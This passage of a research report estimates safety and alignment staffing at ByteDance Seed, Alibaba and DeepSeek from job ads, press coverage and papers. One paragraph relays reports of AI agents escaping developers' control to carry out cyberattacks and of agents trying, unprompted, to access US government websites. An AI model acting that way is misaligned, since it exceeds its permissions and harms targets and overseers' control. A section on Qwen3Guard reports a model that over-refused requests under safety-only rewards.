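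That agreement is weaker than it looks. 80,000 Hours gives no numbers for either company, and its staff decide which jobs are relevant, so the fall might reflect a change in their view of OpenAI's jobs. They also say they have got better at finding jobs over the years, but that would raise the numbers. And if OpenAI had tried to replace everyone who left, its ads would have risen while its staff shrank. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which counts publications, rates OpenAI much better than its reputation.

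### What probably carries over to Chinese labs

The rest of this section is inference, because no Chinese lab has a safety headcount that outsiders could check ads against.

The problem of safety work in other departments should also apply to Chinese labs, and it is probably worse at ByteDance and Alibaba, whose compliance departments predate their AI models. Job ads also go out of date just as fast in China. Outsiders can now track changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* links to a daily archive of both labs' postings, but Epoch AI has published only one snapshot of the Chinese labs' postings, from June.

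The American figures help interpret a lack of safety ads at DeepSeek. In the May tracker, trust and safety plus alignment made up about 15% of Anthropic's openings. If DeepSeek hired in that proportion, the chance of finding no safety ads in 47 independent postings would be less than 0.1%. If the postings came in ten independent batches instead, the chance would rise to about one in five. It would also be about one in five if the 47 postings were independent but DeepSeek's safety share were 3.4%, the share of safety staff that Glass.ai found at the four labs. Finding no safety ads would therefore be fairly good evidence that DeepSeek isn't hiring like Anthropic, but poor evidence that it has a smaller share of safety staff than the American labs.

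A Glass.ai-style search would work much worse in China. Glass.ai's first source was LinkedIn, where a search for Chinese labs' staff would mostly find people in overseas offices or with careers abroad. Chinese labs also publish fewer team pages that could fill the gap. Although the American labs complained that Glass.ai found too few people, its generous definition could include content reviewers at ByteDance and produce a count that is far too high.

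The largest loss is probably the evidence from former employees. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X. The post got 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Coxon had worked on pre-training, so no count of safety staff would have included him. A month later David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety culture. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week. Job ads would not have revealed the OpenAI departures until the company tried to fill the jobs, and perhaps not even then.

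Staff at Chinese labs seem to speak out less often than staff at US labs, at least where foreigners would notice. If DeepSeek or Moonshot lost half of a small safety team, outsiders might see a few changed profiles, or a new job ad that looked like expansion.

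## ByteDance: a separate alignment and preparedness department

Of the five companies, ByteDance has made the most visible change to its safety staffing. The change also lets outsiders test the signals by comparing what they could see in September 2026 with what the company announced in October.

### The email and the recruitment post

On October 13, 2026, The Paper, a state-backed news outlet in Shanghai, reported that Seed had announced a new department, "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness", in an internal email. Yan Lin (严林) would lead it and report to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. According to etnet, the Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team would move into the department. Neither etnet nor the other outlets that relayed the story reported how many people were moving or what Yan had done before.

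The word "preparedness" probably comes from OpenAI's team of that name. According to Lianhe Zaobao's summary, Seed's department will write rules for how models should behave, train models for alignment, build safety evaluations and protective systems, and monitor risks. Its two main goals are to make agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) safer and to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Seed also wants the department to work with outside research institutes and independent evaluators.

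The Paper linked the decision to cyberattacks by AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, added examples the same day. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unexpected behaviour by its agents, and Anthropic had disclosed on October 9 that its agents had tried, without instructions, to access US government websites. According to the outlets, Seed's own reasoning was more commercial, as the team had concluded that safety and alignment would determine whether it could deploy its models on a large scale. Businesses that let an agent into their systems want to know that it will stay within its permissions, so this reasoning supports work on agents more directly than work on biological weapons.

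Seed published a recruitment post on WeChat the day after The Paper's report. According to IT Masters Mag, which relied partly on Reuters, Seed wanted researchers for five areas: safety training at every stage of a model's development, automated testing for vulnerabilities, tools to monitor and explain what models do, test environments for agents, and preparation for emerging risks. It planned to start with ten people, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Most of the five areas belong to frontier safety or to the part of alignment that aims to prevent harm. CBRN appears in the email but not in the accounts of the post, though "emerging risks" probably covers it.

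Seed also promised the team resources, but accounts differ on how much. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that the team would get computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of the frontier-model teams. IT Masters Mag quotes a looser promise, in Spanish, of resources and support in keeping with research on frontier models. That could mean as many chips per researcher as the model teams get, or just enough to run experiments on a large model. OpenAI promised its superalignment team computing power in far more precise terms, and that team still didn't last.

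### What outsiders could see in September

Before October, the Responsible AI team was the obvious place to look for safety staff at Seed. Its stated mission was to promote "safe and sustainable AI by researching its core mechanisms", but most of the papers on its page were on other topics.

In March 2026, ByteDance Seed displayed two papers there. One presents M3-Agent, which watches and listens to its surroundings and answers questions from a long-term memory of what it learns. The other presents PaSa, an agent that searches the academic literature. A small version of PaSa beat a combination of Google and GPT-4o by 37.78% on the share of relevant papers that appear in the top 20 results. By June, ByteDance Seed had replaced the M3-Agent paper with two others. One presents a way to teach an agent to remember only what will help with its tasks, which improved its answers to questions about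 videos by 5% to 7%.

The other new paper comes closest to safety. It proposes that language models retrieve stored knowledge mainly through "function tokens", such as punctuation marks, articles and prepositions, which activate the internal features most useful for predicting what comes next. The researchers mapped the links between tokens and features and found that a small number of function tokens activated most of the features. Research into how models work internally, known as interpretability, fits the team's mission and may one day help developers find dangerous behaviour that tests miss, but this paper is about how models recall knowledge. At most one of the four papers counts as safety research, and only under a generous definition.

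The page shows only selected papers, so this team or others at Seed may have published safety work that Seed chose not to feature.

The two papers on the March page have 12 authors between them, and Yichen He, Yuan Lin and Hang Li worked on both. This isn't a staff list, since at least one author, the mathematician Weinan E, is a professor at Peking University. The new department's head, Yan Lin (surname Yan), is not among the 12 and is a different person from Yuan Lin (surname Lin).

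Hang Li is the best known of the three, and he used the phrase "responsible AI" in an older sense. In *Bytedance's Responsible AI*, a talk he gave as director of the AI lab at Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, he described a company-wide philosophy of openness, accountability, fairness, privacy and security. ByteDance assessed it through measures such as content security, data protection and the variety of its recommendations. At ByteDance, "responsible AI" has meant both the good behaviour of a recommendation system and a research team that mostly published on agents, and neither use referred to frontier safety. Li may also have had little to do with running the team by the autumn. AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Reportedly Restructures Seed Architecture, Further Centralizes Mgmt of Robotics R&D Resources*, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that he had given up the robotics team and become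 an adviser on academic collaborations.

The job ads were a little more encouraging. ByteDance's *Research Scientist* ad for Responsible AI, posted in June 2026 for a job in San Jose, lists three duties. They are to develop foundation models and agents, to make AI more reliable, safe and trustworthy, and to contribute to products "regarding AI safety and AI ethics". Two of the three concern safety, so the job would count as a safety role under a rule that requires most duties to be safety work. But ByteDance didn't ask for safety experience. It wanted research on language models, familiarity with large-scale training and good programming, and it preferred people who had done well in coding competitions.

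ByteDance had advertised almost the same job by October 2025, when it described the team as studying responsible AI "particularly from the viewpoint of AI agents and AI foundation models". It may have been hiring steadily, struggling to fill one post, or keeping an ad up to collect CVs. It was also looking for at least one doctoral student, at $60 an hour, according to Internexxus' *PhD Intern, Responsible AI* (2026).

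Seed had other safety jobs outside the Responsible AI team. In late 2025, ByteDance was looking for someone to lead safety evaluations in Seed's Global Data Team, which also advertised the analyst job that appeared on Outscal. The analyst ad is vague about which failures the evaluations look for, but ByteDance warned applicants for the lead job that they may see hate speech, material about self-harm, violence and content involving child safety. ByteDance would accept degrees in international relations or regional studies and required fluent English and Mandarin. This looks like content safety for models with users in many countries, though the list of harms is explicitly incomplete.

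A keyword search for biologists in job postings could also mislead by picking up capability work. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US* counted nearly 100 open US jobs at Seed in February 2026 and described several kinds, none of them in safety. Some were for people with backgrounds in biology, physics and chemistry. A lab would want such people to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but ByteDance wanted them to build models for drug discovery.

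The label "alignment" was no more reliable. On a staff page from 2024, ByteDance described the work of an "Alignment team" as instruction tuning (training a model on examples of instructions and good responses), reward models, RLHF and similar methods. A page for ByteDance's Top Seed Talent Program, a recruitment scheme, listed the researcher Wanjun Zhong under "Super Alignment and Reasoning Research for LLM". This label resembles the name of OpenAI's superalignment team but adds reasoning, a capability, so it is unclear whether ByteDance meant "super alignment" in the same sense.

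The best clue came in August, when Seed reorganised its model teams. Most outlets concentrated on the four new departments, but a machine-translated item on Webull, a share-trading platform, reports that Seed also appointed separate leaders, whom it doesn't name, for "AI security" and other frontier research directions. "AI security" is probably a translation of AI *anquan*, and its leader may have been Yan Lin, in which case the October email put someone who already led this work in charge of a department. TechNode's short report on the same reorganisation doesn't mention the appointment.

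A reader of this evidence in September would probably have concluded that Seed had a small research team with a safety-related name that worked mostly on agents, plus some evaluators who dealt mostly with harmful content. They would have found almost nothing on CBRN or loss of control. The October announcement is consistent with this. Seed would probably have moved any sizeable group working on severe risks into the new department, but the press accounts mention only the Responsible AI and Chat teams. Those accounts summarize the email, however, and may omit smaller groups.

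### A thousand people in "data and safety"

Also in August, Chinese media reported on a new ByteDance unit whose name overstates its safety work. TechNode described it as a top-level department for "AI data and safety", equal in rank to Seed, Flow and Douyin. Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, an English adaptation of an article by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, called it "AI data and security". Both names presumably translate the same Chinese word, *anquan*.

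The unit's main job is to supply data for all of ByteDance's foundation models. Its staff set standards for data, find and buy it, generate it artificially, clean it and check its quality. The unit grew partly out of a team of about 100 people that Fu Yue, a member of TikTok's founding team, set up in 2023. ByteDance began merging other data teams into it in early June 2026, and Cheng puts the merged unit at around 1,000 people. A reader who took the unit's name literally could count them all as safety staff, which would be more than twice the 373 that Glass.ai found at the four American labs combined.

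The name is partly accurate. Fu's team included security and compliance staff, and the unit's head, Wang Yinglei (Adam Wang in Cheng's article), used to run platform responsibility at TikTok. The safety evaluators may be in the unit too. TechNode calls the original team a "global data team", and ByteDance advertised the evaluators' jobs under Seed's "Global Data Team". According to Cheng, Fu's team had taken over buying and checking data for Seed's models. If these are all the same team, the evaluators may have left Seed for the data unit over the summer, and the October department would not include them. In a count of Seed's staff alone, safety jobs would then seem to disappear even though the same people were still doing the same work.

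Nobody outside ByteDance seems to know how many of the 1,000 do any kind of safety work. If 5% did, that would be 50 people, probably more than the October department, with its ten new researchers, would add over several rounds of hiring. Judging by the ads and the staff Cheng describes, most of them would work on content safety or compliance.

### Moved staff and new staff

Everyone the reports place in the October department already worked at ByteDance. The Responsible AI team may have received little more than a new name and a new manager. The Chat staff are harder to identify because the email could refer to more than one ByteDance group.

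On September 22, three weeks before the news of the department, ITHome's *拿下 2 亿日活跃用户后，消息称字节跳动豆包收缩对话团队* relayed a LatePost report on both groups. One was a product team of about 50 people that worked on the quality of Doubao's conversations, and ByteDance was cutting it by about half. The other was Product Posttrain-Chat, a Seed department that trains Seed's base models further for use in Doubao. It was also shrinking because Doubao needed less from it, and some of its staff had already moved to other Seed departments. Part of the reason may be that, around June, it had merged several small models behind Doubao's conversations into one. The October email concerned Seed, so "Chat team" most likely refers to Product Posttrain-Chat.

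This suggests that the safety department may have taken in people whom Seed no longer needed for chat, though none of the reports makes that connection. A more favorable explanation is that these people may have been Seed's most experienced alignment staff, since training a public chatbot involves teaching it which requests to refuse and how to treat vulnerable users. Someone who knew which employees had moved could probably tell from their earlier work which explanation holds, or whether both do.

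There are no numbers for either team, but an invented example shows how counting staff could mislead. Suppose that 12 people came from Responsible AI, 15 came from Chat, and Seed then hired ten from outside. Someone who compared team pages a year apart would see a safety team of 12 become a department of 37, although ByteDance had gained only ten employees. Some of those ten could also be filling jobs it was already advertising, since the Responsible AI team had been recruiting in San Jose, one of the three cities in the October post.

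A renamed team can still take on new work. Before October, nothing on the Responsible AI page concerned weapons, monitoring or agents that exceed their permissions. ByteDance has now put these people in a department that covers all three. If they work on these subjects, frontier safety staffing has grown even without new hires. If they keep writing papers about agent memory, it has grown only by however many of the ten join.

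### Ten researchers in a lab of hundreds

Whether ten is a lot depends on Seed's size, and the published figures are poor. In June 2025 UDN, citing ITHome, reported that Seed had more than 200 people in 2024 and estimated perhaps more than 300 for 2025. That estimate is now well over a year old. If Seed then grew by another 50%, it had about 450 people by mid-2026.

LLMpeople, an anonymous online directory, listed 422 researchers on its *ByteDance Seed* page in May 2026. This is close to 450, but that may be a coincidence. The directory collects names from technical reports and other public sources, and it lists one doctoral student at an American university under Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Seed page probably includes people who have left or never worked there full time, and omits employees who haven't been named in a report.

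| Total | Basis | Ten researchers as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | press estimate of Seed's regular employees, 2025 | 3.3% |
| 422 | names in an anonymous directory, May 2026 | 2.4% |
| 450 | the 2025 estimate plus another 50% | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | outside estimate of everyone working on Doubao, 2025 | 0.5% |

The 3.3% isn't comparable to the 3.4% that Glass.ai found at the American labs, because Glass.ai divided by all employees, including sales and office staff, while Seed is a research unit. As a share of researchers alone, the American figure would be higher. But the ten hires would join an unknown number of existing staff, so if ByteDance fills all the posts, the department's share of Seed must be larger than any figure in the table.

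On April 1, 2026, according to Huanqiu's *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (2026), Seed began looking for about 100 graduates worldwide to work on large models. Its public target of ten safety researchers is about a tenth of that target for a single graduating class. The comparison isn't quite fair, because safety researchers with a track record are scarcer and more expensive than graduates, and some of the graduates could join the new department. Seed also described the ten as a first step. Still, the hiring figures give no reason to expect the department to rival Seed's model-building teams in size.

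### Was Seed the first?

The Paper reported that Seed was the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. Many outlets repeated the claim, but the near-identical wording in the Chinese reports suggests that they worked from one text, which may have come from ByteDance. In etnet's summary, the claim follows the phrase "據了解" ("it is understood"), which Chinese journalists use when they don't name a source. ITHome, which credited Sina Tech, printed nearly the same sentence as plain fact. IT Masters Mag notes that Reuters attributed the claim to The Paper.

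An earlier department at a rival would disprove the claim that Seed's was the first of its kind, but outsiders would struggle to find one because Chinese labs rarely publish their structures. The answer also depends on which teams and organizations count. Alibaba has safety teams, but they are spread across a large group. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework for managing frontier risks, but people may disagree about whether to include a state-backed institute. ByteDance itself had an "Alignment team" in 2024, and Seed listed "Responsible AI" among its teams until October. The new department combines alignment with severe risks, and its head reports directly to the head of the lab. In that narrow sense the claim is plausible, and nobody seems to have named an earlier example.

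The Paper's report also included the explanation that most Chinese model teams had left safety and alignment to company-wide compliance. The evidence from ByteDance only partly supports this. Content-safety and compliance staff worked outside Seed, for example in the Singapore team that looks for risks on ByteDance's international products and in the data team that grew into the data and safety unit. Li's account of responsible AI emphasizes content and privacy, which also sounds like compliance work. But the Responsible AI team, the first evaluators' jobs, and the training that taught Doubao to refuse requests were all in Seed. ByteDance seems to have kept content checks largely in compliance while leaving research and training with the model builders.

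If The Paper's explanation is right, the October department would contain only a minority of ByteDance's safety staff in the broad sense, because the reports describe transfers from Responsible AI and Chat and none from compliance. Its headcount would be a poor measure of how many people ByteDance employs to keep Doubao within the law. It may be close to a complete count of frontier safety staff, though, because none of the ads or reports from other parts of the company describes work on CBRN or loss of control.

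There is some tension between the explanation and Seed's decision. Compliance departments exist to meet legal requirements, and if Seed's existing approach satisfied regulators, it had little reason to change. Any account of Seed's motives is a guess, but its remark about large-scale deployment suggests that it thought customers would want more than regulators did, at least from agents. It may also have thought that a department with a familiar English name would attract foreign researchers more easily than a compliance office would.

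### After October

Specialists noticed the department straight away. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes international work on AI safety, mentioned it in the subtitle of the October 15 issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

On November 17, about five weeks after the WeChat post, ByteDance Seed's careers page still invited "10 top researchers worldwide", directly below its campus recruitment, and named no one it had hired. This doesn't show that recruitment is going badly, because five weeks is a short time to recruit senior researchers, many of whom would have to leave other jobs, and companies sometimes forget to update banners. Seed asks people to join it in "advancing model capabilities and safety in tandem", so some of the ten may spend part of their time making agents more capable. That would make them hard to classify as safety or capabilities staff even if outsiders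 knew all their names.

Several of Seed's plans would produce public evidence if it carried them out. It could publish its rules for model behaviour, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Independent evaluators could report testing a ByteDance model before release, and universities could publish joint papers with Yan's staff. None of these would reveal the department's size, but a lab with only a handful of people on the work would struggle to produce all of them within a year.

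## Alibaba: safety work spread across a large group

Alibaba has announced no department like ByteDance's, but in November 2026 it released a model whose safety training covered weapons of mass destruction. According to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*, which relays the South China Morning Post, Alibaba used dedicated datasets and extra post-training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Qwen4-Max, its most advanced model. *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, from the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, adds that Alibaba kept training material useful for finding and fixing software flaws and left out material meant to improve attacks. Alibaba said its internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could greatly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks.

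If the company's own claims are roughly true, somebody at Alibaba works on frontier safety at least part of the time. The press accounts don't name these people or their unit, and some may be lawyers or compliance staff. The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot scaled down their models' offensive cyber abilities after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba also withheld Qwen4-Max's weights, the files outsiders would need to run and modify the full model.

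### Two reorganisations in three months

Alibaba reorganized its AI business twice in 2026, so anyone looking for its safety staff first has to work out which units exist. According to CNA's *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group*, chief executive Eddie Wu took charge of a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, on March 16. It combined five units: Tongyi Laboratory, which built the Qwen models; a business selling access to models; and three units called Qwen, Wukong and AI Innovation. The Decoder's *Alibaba consolidates AI efforts under new business unit led by CEO* also lists the workplace app DingTalk and Quark-branded devices, such as smart glasses, as part of the group.

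On June 8, Alibaba merged the Tongyi model division with its Future Life Lab to form Token Foundry, which also reports to Wu, according to the news portal ifeng's (凤凰网) *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026). Token Foundry belongs to Token Hub and has the same rank as the Qwen and Wukong divisions, according to DoNews' *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026). No outlet seems to have reported any change since.

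"Qwen" refers to a family of models, the research team that signs the papers, and a division that probably runs the consumer apps. The people who train the Qwen models now work in Token Foundry, not in the Qwen division. A safety job in the Qwen division might mean reviewing the apps' answers to users, while one in Token Foundry might mean training the model to refuse.

*Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026) describes a company looking for new sources of growth. None of the reports on either reorganisation mentions safety, but this is very weak evidence about safety staffing, since a journalist covering a merger of this size would probably leave out a small safety team even if one moved.

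Alibaba's model lab, Tongyi Laboratory, had a safety team, or at least a head of safety. *阿里巴巴联合上海人工智能实验室发布AI白皮书* (Li Wenyao 李文瑶, April 1, 2026) names Zhang Rong (张荣) in that role. Zhang's staff probably moved into Token Foundry in June with the rest of the model division, though nobody has reported it. Tongyi had a head of safety six months before ByteDance Seed set up its safety department. The Paper's claim that Seed was first could still be true, because Zhang may not have run a separate department.

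Zhang's title, 安全负责人, could equally mean head of safety or head of security, and the work Zhang described is somewhere between the two. Zhang explained that AI agents are at most risk when they use tools and run code, and that both depend on the code the underlying model writes. Alibaba therefore drew on the experience of a security team with a history of more than 20 years to build training data from around ten million real software vulnerabilities, and used the data at every stage of Qwen's training. A model trained this way should write more secure code, but may be just as likely to help someone who wants to make a weapon. An outsider counting the model lab's safety staff could miss the security experts who supplied the vulnerabilities if they work in another part of the group.

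### Who made Qwen3Guard

Individual names are easier to find in papers. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of small models that check the conversations of larger ones. They read a user's request or a chatbot's answer and label it safe, controversial or unsafe. One version judges the complete text, while the other judges each token (a word or part of a word) as the chatbot produces it, so the operator can stop a harmful answer before it is finished.

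Most of this work is content safety. Qwen3Guard sorts harmful material into nine categories, including sexual content, self-harm, copyright violations and "politically sensitive topics", which Zhao and colleagues define as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. It puts weapons under violence and hacking under non-violent illegal acts. It has no category for CBRN weapons or loss of control.

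The team also used Qwen3Guard for alignment. It trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that Qwen3Guard classified as safe. When that was the only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing a very large number of requests. The team then added a penalty for refusing too much and a reward for good answers. The model's safety score, measured by a separate classifier, rose from about 60 to over 97, and the model stayed helpful. The same people therefore did two of the four kinds of safety work.

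Zhao and colleagues sign as the "Qwen Team" and give no departments, so it is hard to tell which units did the work. They list ten core contributors and 33 others. Seven of the ten core contributors are also credited on the first Qwen technical report, from 2023, and some of them had responsibilities well beyond Qwen3Guard. Junyang Lin headed the Qwen team, Bowen Yu led post-training, and Jingren Zhou was a key figure in building the Tongyi models from scratch. Counting any of those three as safety staff would be a mistake.

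That leaves three core contributors, Haiquan Zhao, Chenhan Yuan and Xiaomeng Hu, who weren't on the 2023 list. The number of people who worked mainly on Qwen3Guard is probably closer to three than 43, but this is a guess. Some of the 33 may have worked on it full time. Only two of the 33 were on the 2023 list, so many could be newer members of the Qwen team or people from other parts of Alibaba. The project also relied on human annotators, who may not be listed.

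One of the 33 is named Rong Zhang. This may be Tongyi's head of safety, which would link the paper to that team, but the name is common and nothing else confirms the match.

Within nine months of the report, three of the ten core contributors it listed had left the team or changed jobs. Lin left in early March 2026, the third senior Qwen executive to go that year according to CNA, and Yu joined ByteDance Seed the same month. In June, Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist and started setting up a new AI research institute.

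Alibaba's job ads probably would not have revealed the Qwen3Guard project. Building Qwen3Guard required fine-tuning, synthetic data, machine translation and reinforcement learning, which are skills listed in ordinary post-training ads. Alibaba also seems to have staffed the project partly with existing employees. Outsiders would have learned about it from the paper, after the work was finished.

### Safety work outside the model lab

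Alibaba has a group-level AI governance and sustainable development laboratory, directed by Xue Hui (薛晖). Xue and Zhang spoke at the launch of a white paper on responsible technology that Alibaba wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It was the fourth consecutive year that Alibaba had published on AI governance. Li Wenyao's account of the launch doesn't include the size of either team or how they divide the work.

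Other people enforce the rules for using Qwen. Alibaba's *Model Governance* bans uses such as child sexual abuse material, fraud and the promotion of terrorism, and describes enforcement through automated checks, human review and user reports. The human reviewers would belong in a broad count of safety staff, but Alibaba doesn't specify how many there are or where they work. Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max to guard against CBRN weapons, but the list of prohibited uses doesn't mention them, so the policy page is a poor guide to what the model's trainers do.

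Alibaba Cloud does a third kind of work. Its *AI Red Teaming* describes a service that tests customers' models and agents for weaknesses such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that trick a model) and data leakage. A search for "red-teaming" would find any job ads for this service, and someone using the search terms suggested earlier for Chinese labs would count them as frontier safety, although the duties are information security and the systems under test belong mainly to customers. Alibaba Cloud also does compliance work by helping to write safety rules. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, names it among the organisations that drafted a Chinese safety standard for generative AI.

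Ant Group, the affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay, has its own Security Lab. The lab's chief scientist, Wang Weiqiang, has described platforms for cleaning training data, putting guardrails around large models and detecting problems such as hallucinations, bias and leaks, according to *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang's Speech on Large-Model Security*, a post from Ant's technology account, AntTech. Ant also won a prize in 2025 for a joint project with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. AntTech's *How AI Large Models Are Revolutionizing Multimodal Content Safety* describes the large model the team built to recognise risky content across online services.

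Wang's guardrails at Ant make AI models safer, whereas Ant's prize-winning project uses an AI model to moderate other content, such as images that people upload. Only staff on the first project belong in a count of people who make AI safe, but a job title like "large-model content safety engineer" would fit staff on both.

### What Alibaba advertises

Alibaba was the only one of the six companies in Epoch AI's snapshot with job ads in all eight areas tabulated. The two ads that Epoch AI describes have little to do with safety. One, from the Qwen team, was for someone "responsible for core algorithm R&D and technical deployment" of a voice assistant for cars. The other was for a robotics job and treated a passion for artificial general intelligence as a bonus. The ad paired that passion with the future of robotics, whereas at American labs an interest in general AI sometimes goes with an interest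 in its dangers.

A much larger hiring drive gives outsiders little more evidence of safety staffing. Alibaba's Intelligent Information Business Group, its consumer AI arm, sought to fill nearly 1,000 openings, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's consumer-facing AI arm launches nearly 1,000-person hiring drive*. The article lists specialists in language models, image and speech recognition, training engineering, agents and hardware, but doesn't mention safety. A news summary of 1,000 jobs could easily omit 20 safety jobs, so the omission shows only that safety wasn't a main purpose of the drive.

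Alibaba's *Join ROCK and the Intelligent Engine AI Infra Team* gives the most detailed account of a team's work. The team recruits engineers to build large-scale training environments for AI agents, which Alibaba uses for post-training, evaluation and producing data. None of the team's focus areas is a safety area, but test environments for agents were one of five areas in ByteDance Seed's October recruitment for its safety department. Building such environments can help a lab catch an agent that exceeds its permissions, or simply make the agent more capable. Because Alibaba classes the work as infrastructure, a search for safety ads would count this kind of work at ByteDance but miss it at Alibaba.

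The voice-assistant, robotics and training-environment jobs don't fit any of the four kinds of safety work, and none of them mentions severe risks. No outside analysis seems to have identified a safety ad among Alibaba's or Ant's postings, though some may exist. The ads are on Alibaba Talent, the company's recruitment site, and the Intelligent Engine team also invites people to email a CV or ask someone at Alibaba for a referral.

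### Where the lab ends

Deciding which staff to count is also hard at ByteDance, but one unit there, Seed, builds the main models. At Alibaba, model-building is itself split between units. Alibaba says a team in its Intelligent Engine unit builds the model-training infrastructure for the whole group, including frameworks for pre-training and post-training. Intelligent Engine belongs to the holding company's platform technology organisation, not to Token Foundry. Counting only Token Foundry staff would therefore leave out engineers as well as safety staff, and could make the safety share look too high or too low.

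Epoch AI faced a similar problem when it compared companies' commercial strategies, and left out Seed and Qwen because their parent companies might handle sales and marketing for them. The parent companies may also handle safety for them, but a count of safety staff at Chinese labs can't leave out the two largest groups.

An invented example shows how much the boundary matters. Suppose Token Foundry has 1,000 people, 30 of whom work mainly on safety. Another 300 people elsewhere in the group work on the same models, and 40 of them do safety work, such as reviewing conversations in the Qwen app. Suppose 3,000 more people police fake goods, scams and payments, and the group and Ant together employ 100,000 people.

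| Boundary | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token Foundry only | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Everyone working on Alibaba's models, in any unit | 70 | 1,300 | 5.4% |
| The whole group and Ant | 3,070 | 100,000 | 3.1% |

The first and last rows have nearly the same share, although the larger count is about 100 times the smaller and consists mostly of people whose work is unrelated to the safety of AI models. A reader who saw only "about 3%" couldn't tell which count it came from. If five of the 70 worked on severe risks, these frontier safety staff would be 0.5% of Token Foundry (if all five worked there) and 0.005% of the whole group.

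The middle row is the best measure of how many people make Alibaba's models safe, but it is also the hardest to count, because an outsider has to know what each person does. A researcher would have to search the whole group's ads and keep only those whose duties concern Alibaba's own models. That rule would include someone who reviews Qwen's conversations and exclude someone who looks for counterfeit handbags, even if both use the same software. It would exclude the cloud unit's red-teamers unless they also test Qwen. Whether to include Ant is a matter of judgment, since it is an affiliate with its own security lab, so it is safest to count it separately and report both totals.

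These boundaries would not help much in identifying who worked on CBRN risks in Qwen4-Max. It could have been a few post-training researchers in Token Foundry, members of Zhang's team or a group that has never appeared in public. Alibaba plans to release smaller Qwen4 models that anyone can download. If it publishes a technical report with them, as it did for Qwen3Guard, the list of contributors might help, because outsiders could look for names that also appear in Alibaba's safety papers.

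## DeepSeek: rapid hiring and few visible safety roles

DeepSeek had only a few hundred employees in 2026, so its safety staff, if it has any, may be two or three people who also do other jobs, whereas Alibaba's could be working in any of several units. DeepSeek advertised jobs throughout the year, but none of those that journalists, analysts and job sites have named is for safety, alignment or red-teaming. The closest are jobs evaluating AI agents, one of which includes a cybersecurity project.

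### Openings and staff by date

DeepSeek was advertising 17 jobs in March 2026. Bloomberg Law named three, all for work on agents, including an "Agent Data Evaluation Expert". Resumegeni's *测试开发工程师(北京/杭州)* (2026), a job site's copy of a DeepSeek ad from that month, also lists the company's eight newest openings, which are the same three agent jobs and others in procurement, search, app development, operations and software testing. The software tester checks that DeepSeek's apps work, so a search for "testing" (测试) would find a job unrelated to how the model behaves.

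By June 23, Epoch AI had found 47 DeepSeek postings. Only one was for sales, and DeepSeek had postings in two of the eight areas in Epoch AI's table, coding and companion chatbots. UDN's *下一代AI人才需求是什麼？*, citing Blue Whale News, reports that DeepSeek had 121 openings on BOSS Zhipin at about the same time.

Nobody seems to have compared the two lists, but the way each site divides up jobs could explain much of the gap. UDN reports that DeepSeek's Harness team, which builds the software that turns a model into an agent, wanted researchers and engineers, both as interns and as full-time staff, and full-time product managers. A site would show three ads if it listed each job once, five if it listed internships separately, and ten if it also listed Beijing and Hangzhou separately. Some of the 121 may also have been old.

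A lack of safety roles among the 121 ads would be weaker evidence if the ads repeated the same 47 jobs. If 3% of DeepSeek's ads were for safety over the long run, the chance of finding none would be about 2.5% with 121 separate ads, but 24% with 47 repeated jobs.

On June 25, DeepSeek announced on WeChat that it wanted to at least double every department, and it listed 33 kinds of job in seven areas. The Strategist dates the announcement to June 15, which is probably a mistake, because the Beijing News's *DeepSeek发布招聘信息* (2026) covered it as news late on June 25. The 47 postings Epoch AI counted therefore predate the hiring drive, and nobody has published a comparable count since.

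DeepSeek opened about 150 positions in September, mainly for engineers with two to ten years' experience. Global Times noted that none of the positions were for AI research, so the hiring drive provides almost no evidence about safety research at DeepSeek.

The hiring continued through the autumn. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng that DeepSeek was expanding its team quickly and presenting growth plans to investors. By the end of November, DeepSeek was recruiting interns and full-time staff for two new agent teams, one working on an agent for office tasks such as writing documents and making slides, and the other on an agent that operates a computer as a person would.

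| Date | Openings | Where | Estimated staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 52 | BOSS Zhipin and other sites | about 150 |
| March 2026 | 17 | DeepSeek's recruiting site | no estimate |
| June 23, 2026 | 47 | Epoch AI's snapshot | about 300 |
| June 2026 | 121 | BOSS Zhipin | about 300 |
| June 25, 2026 | 33 kinds of job | WeChat announcement | about 300 |
| September 2026 | about 150 | announcement by a team head | 300 to 500 |
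| December 2026 | two agent teams, no total | DeepSeek's careers site | no estimate |

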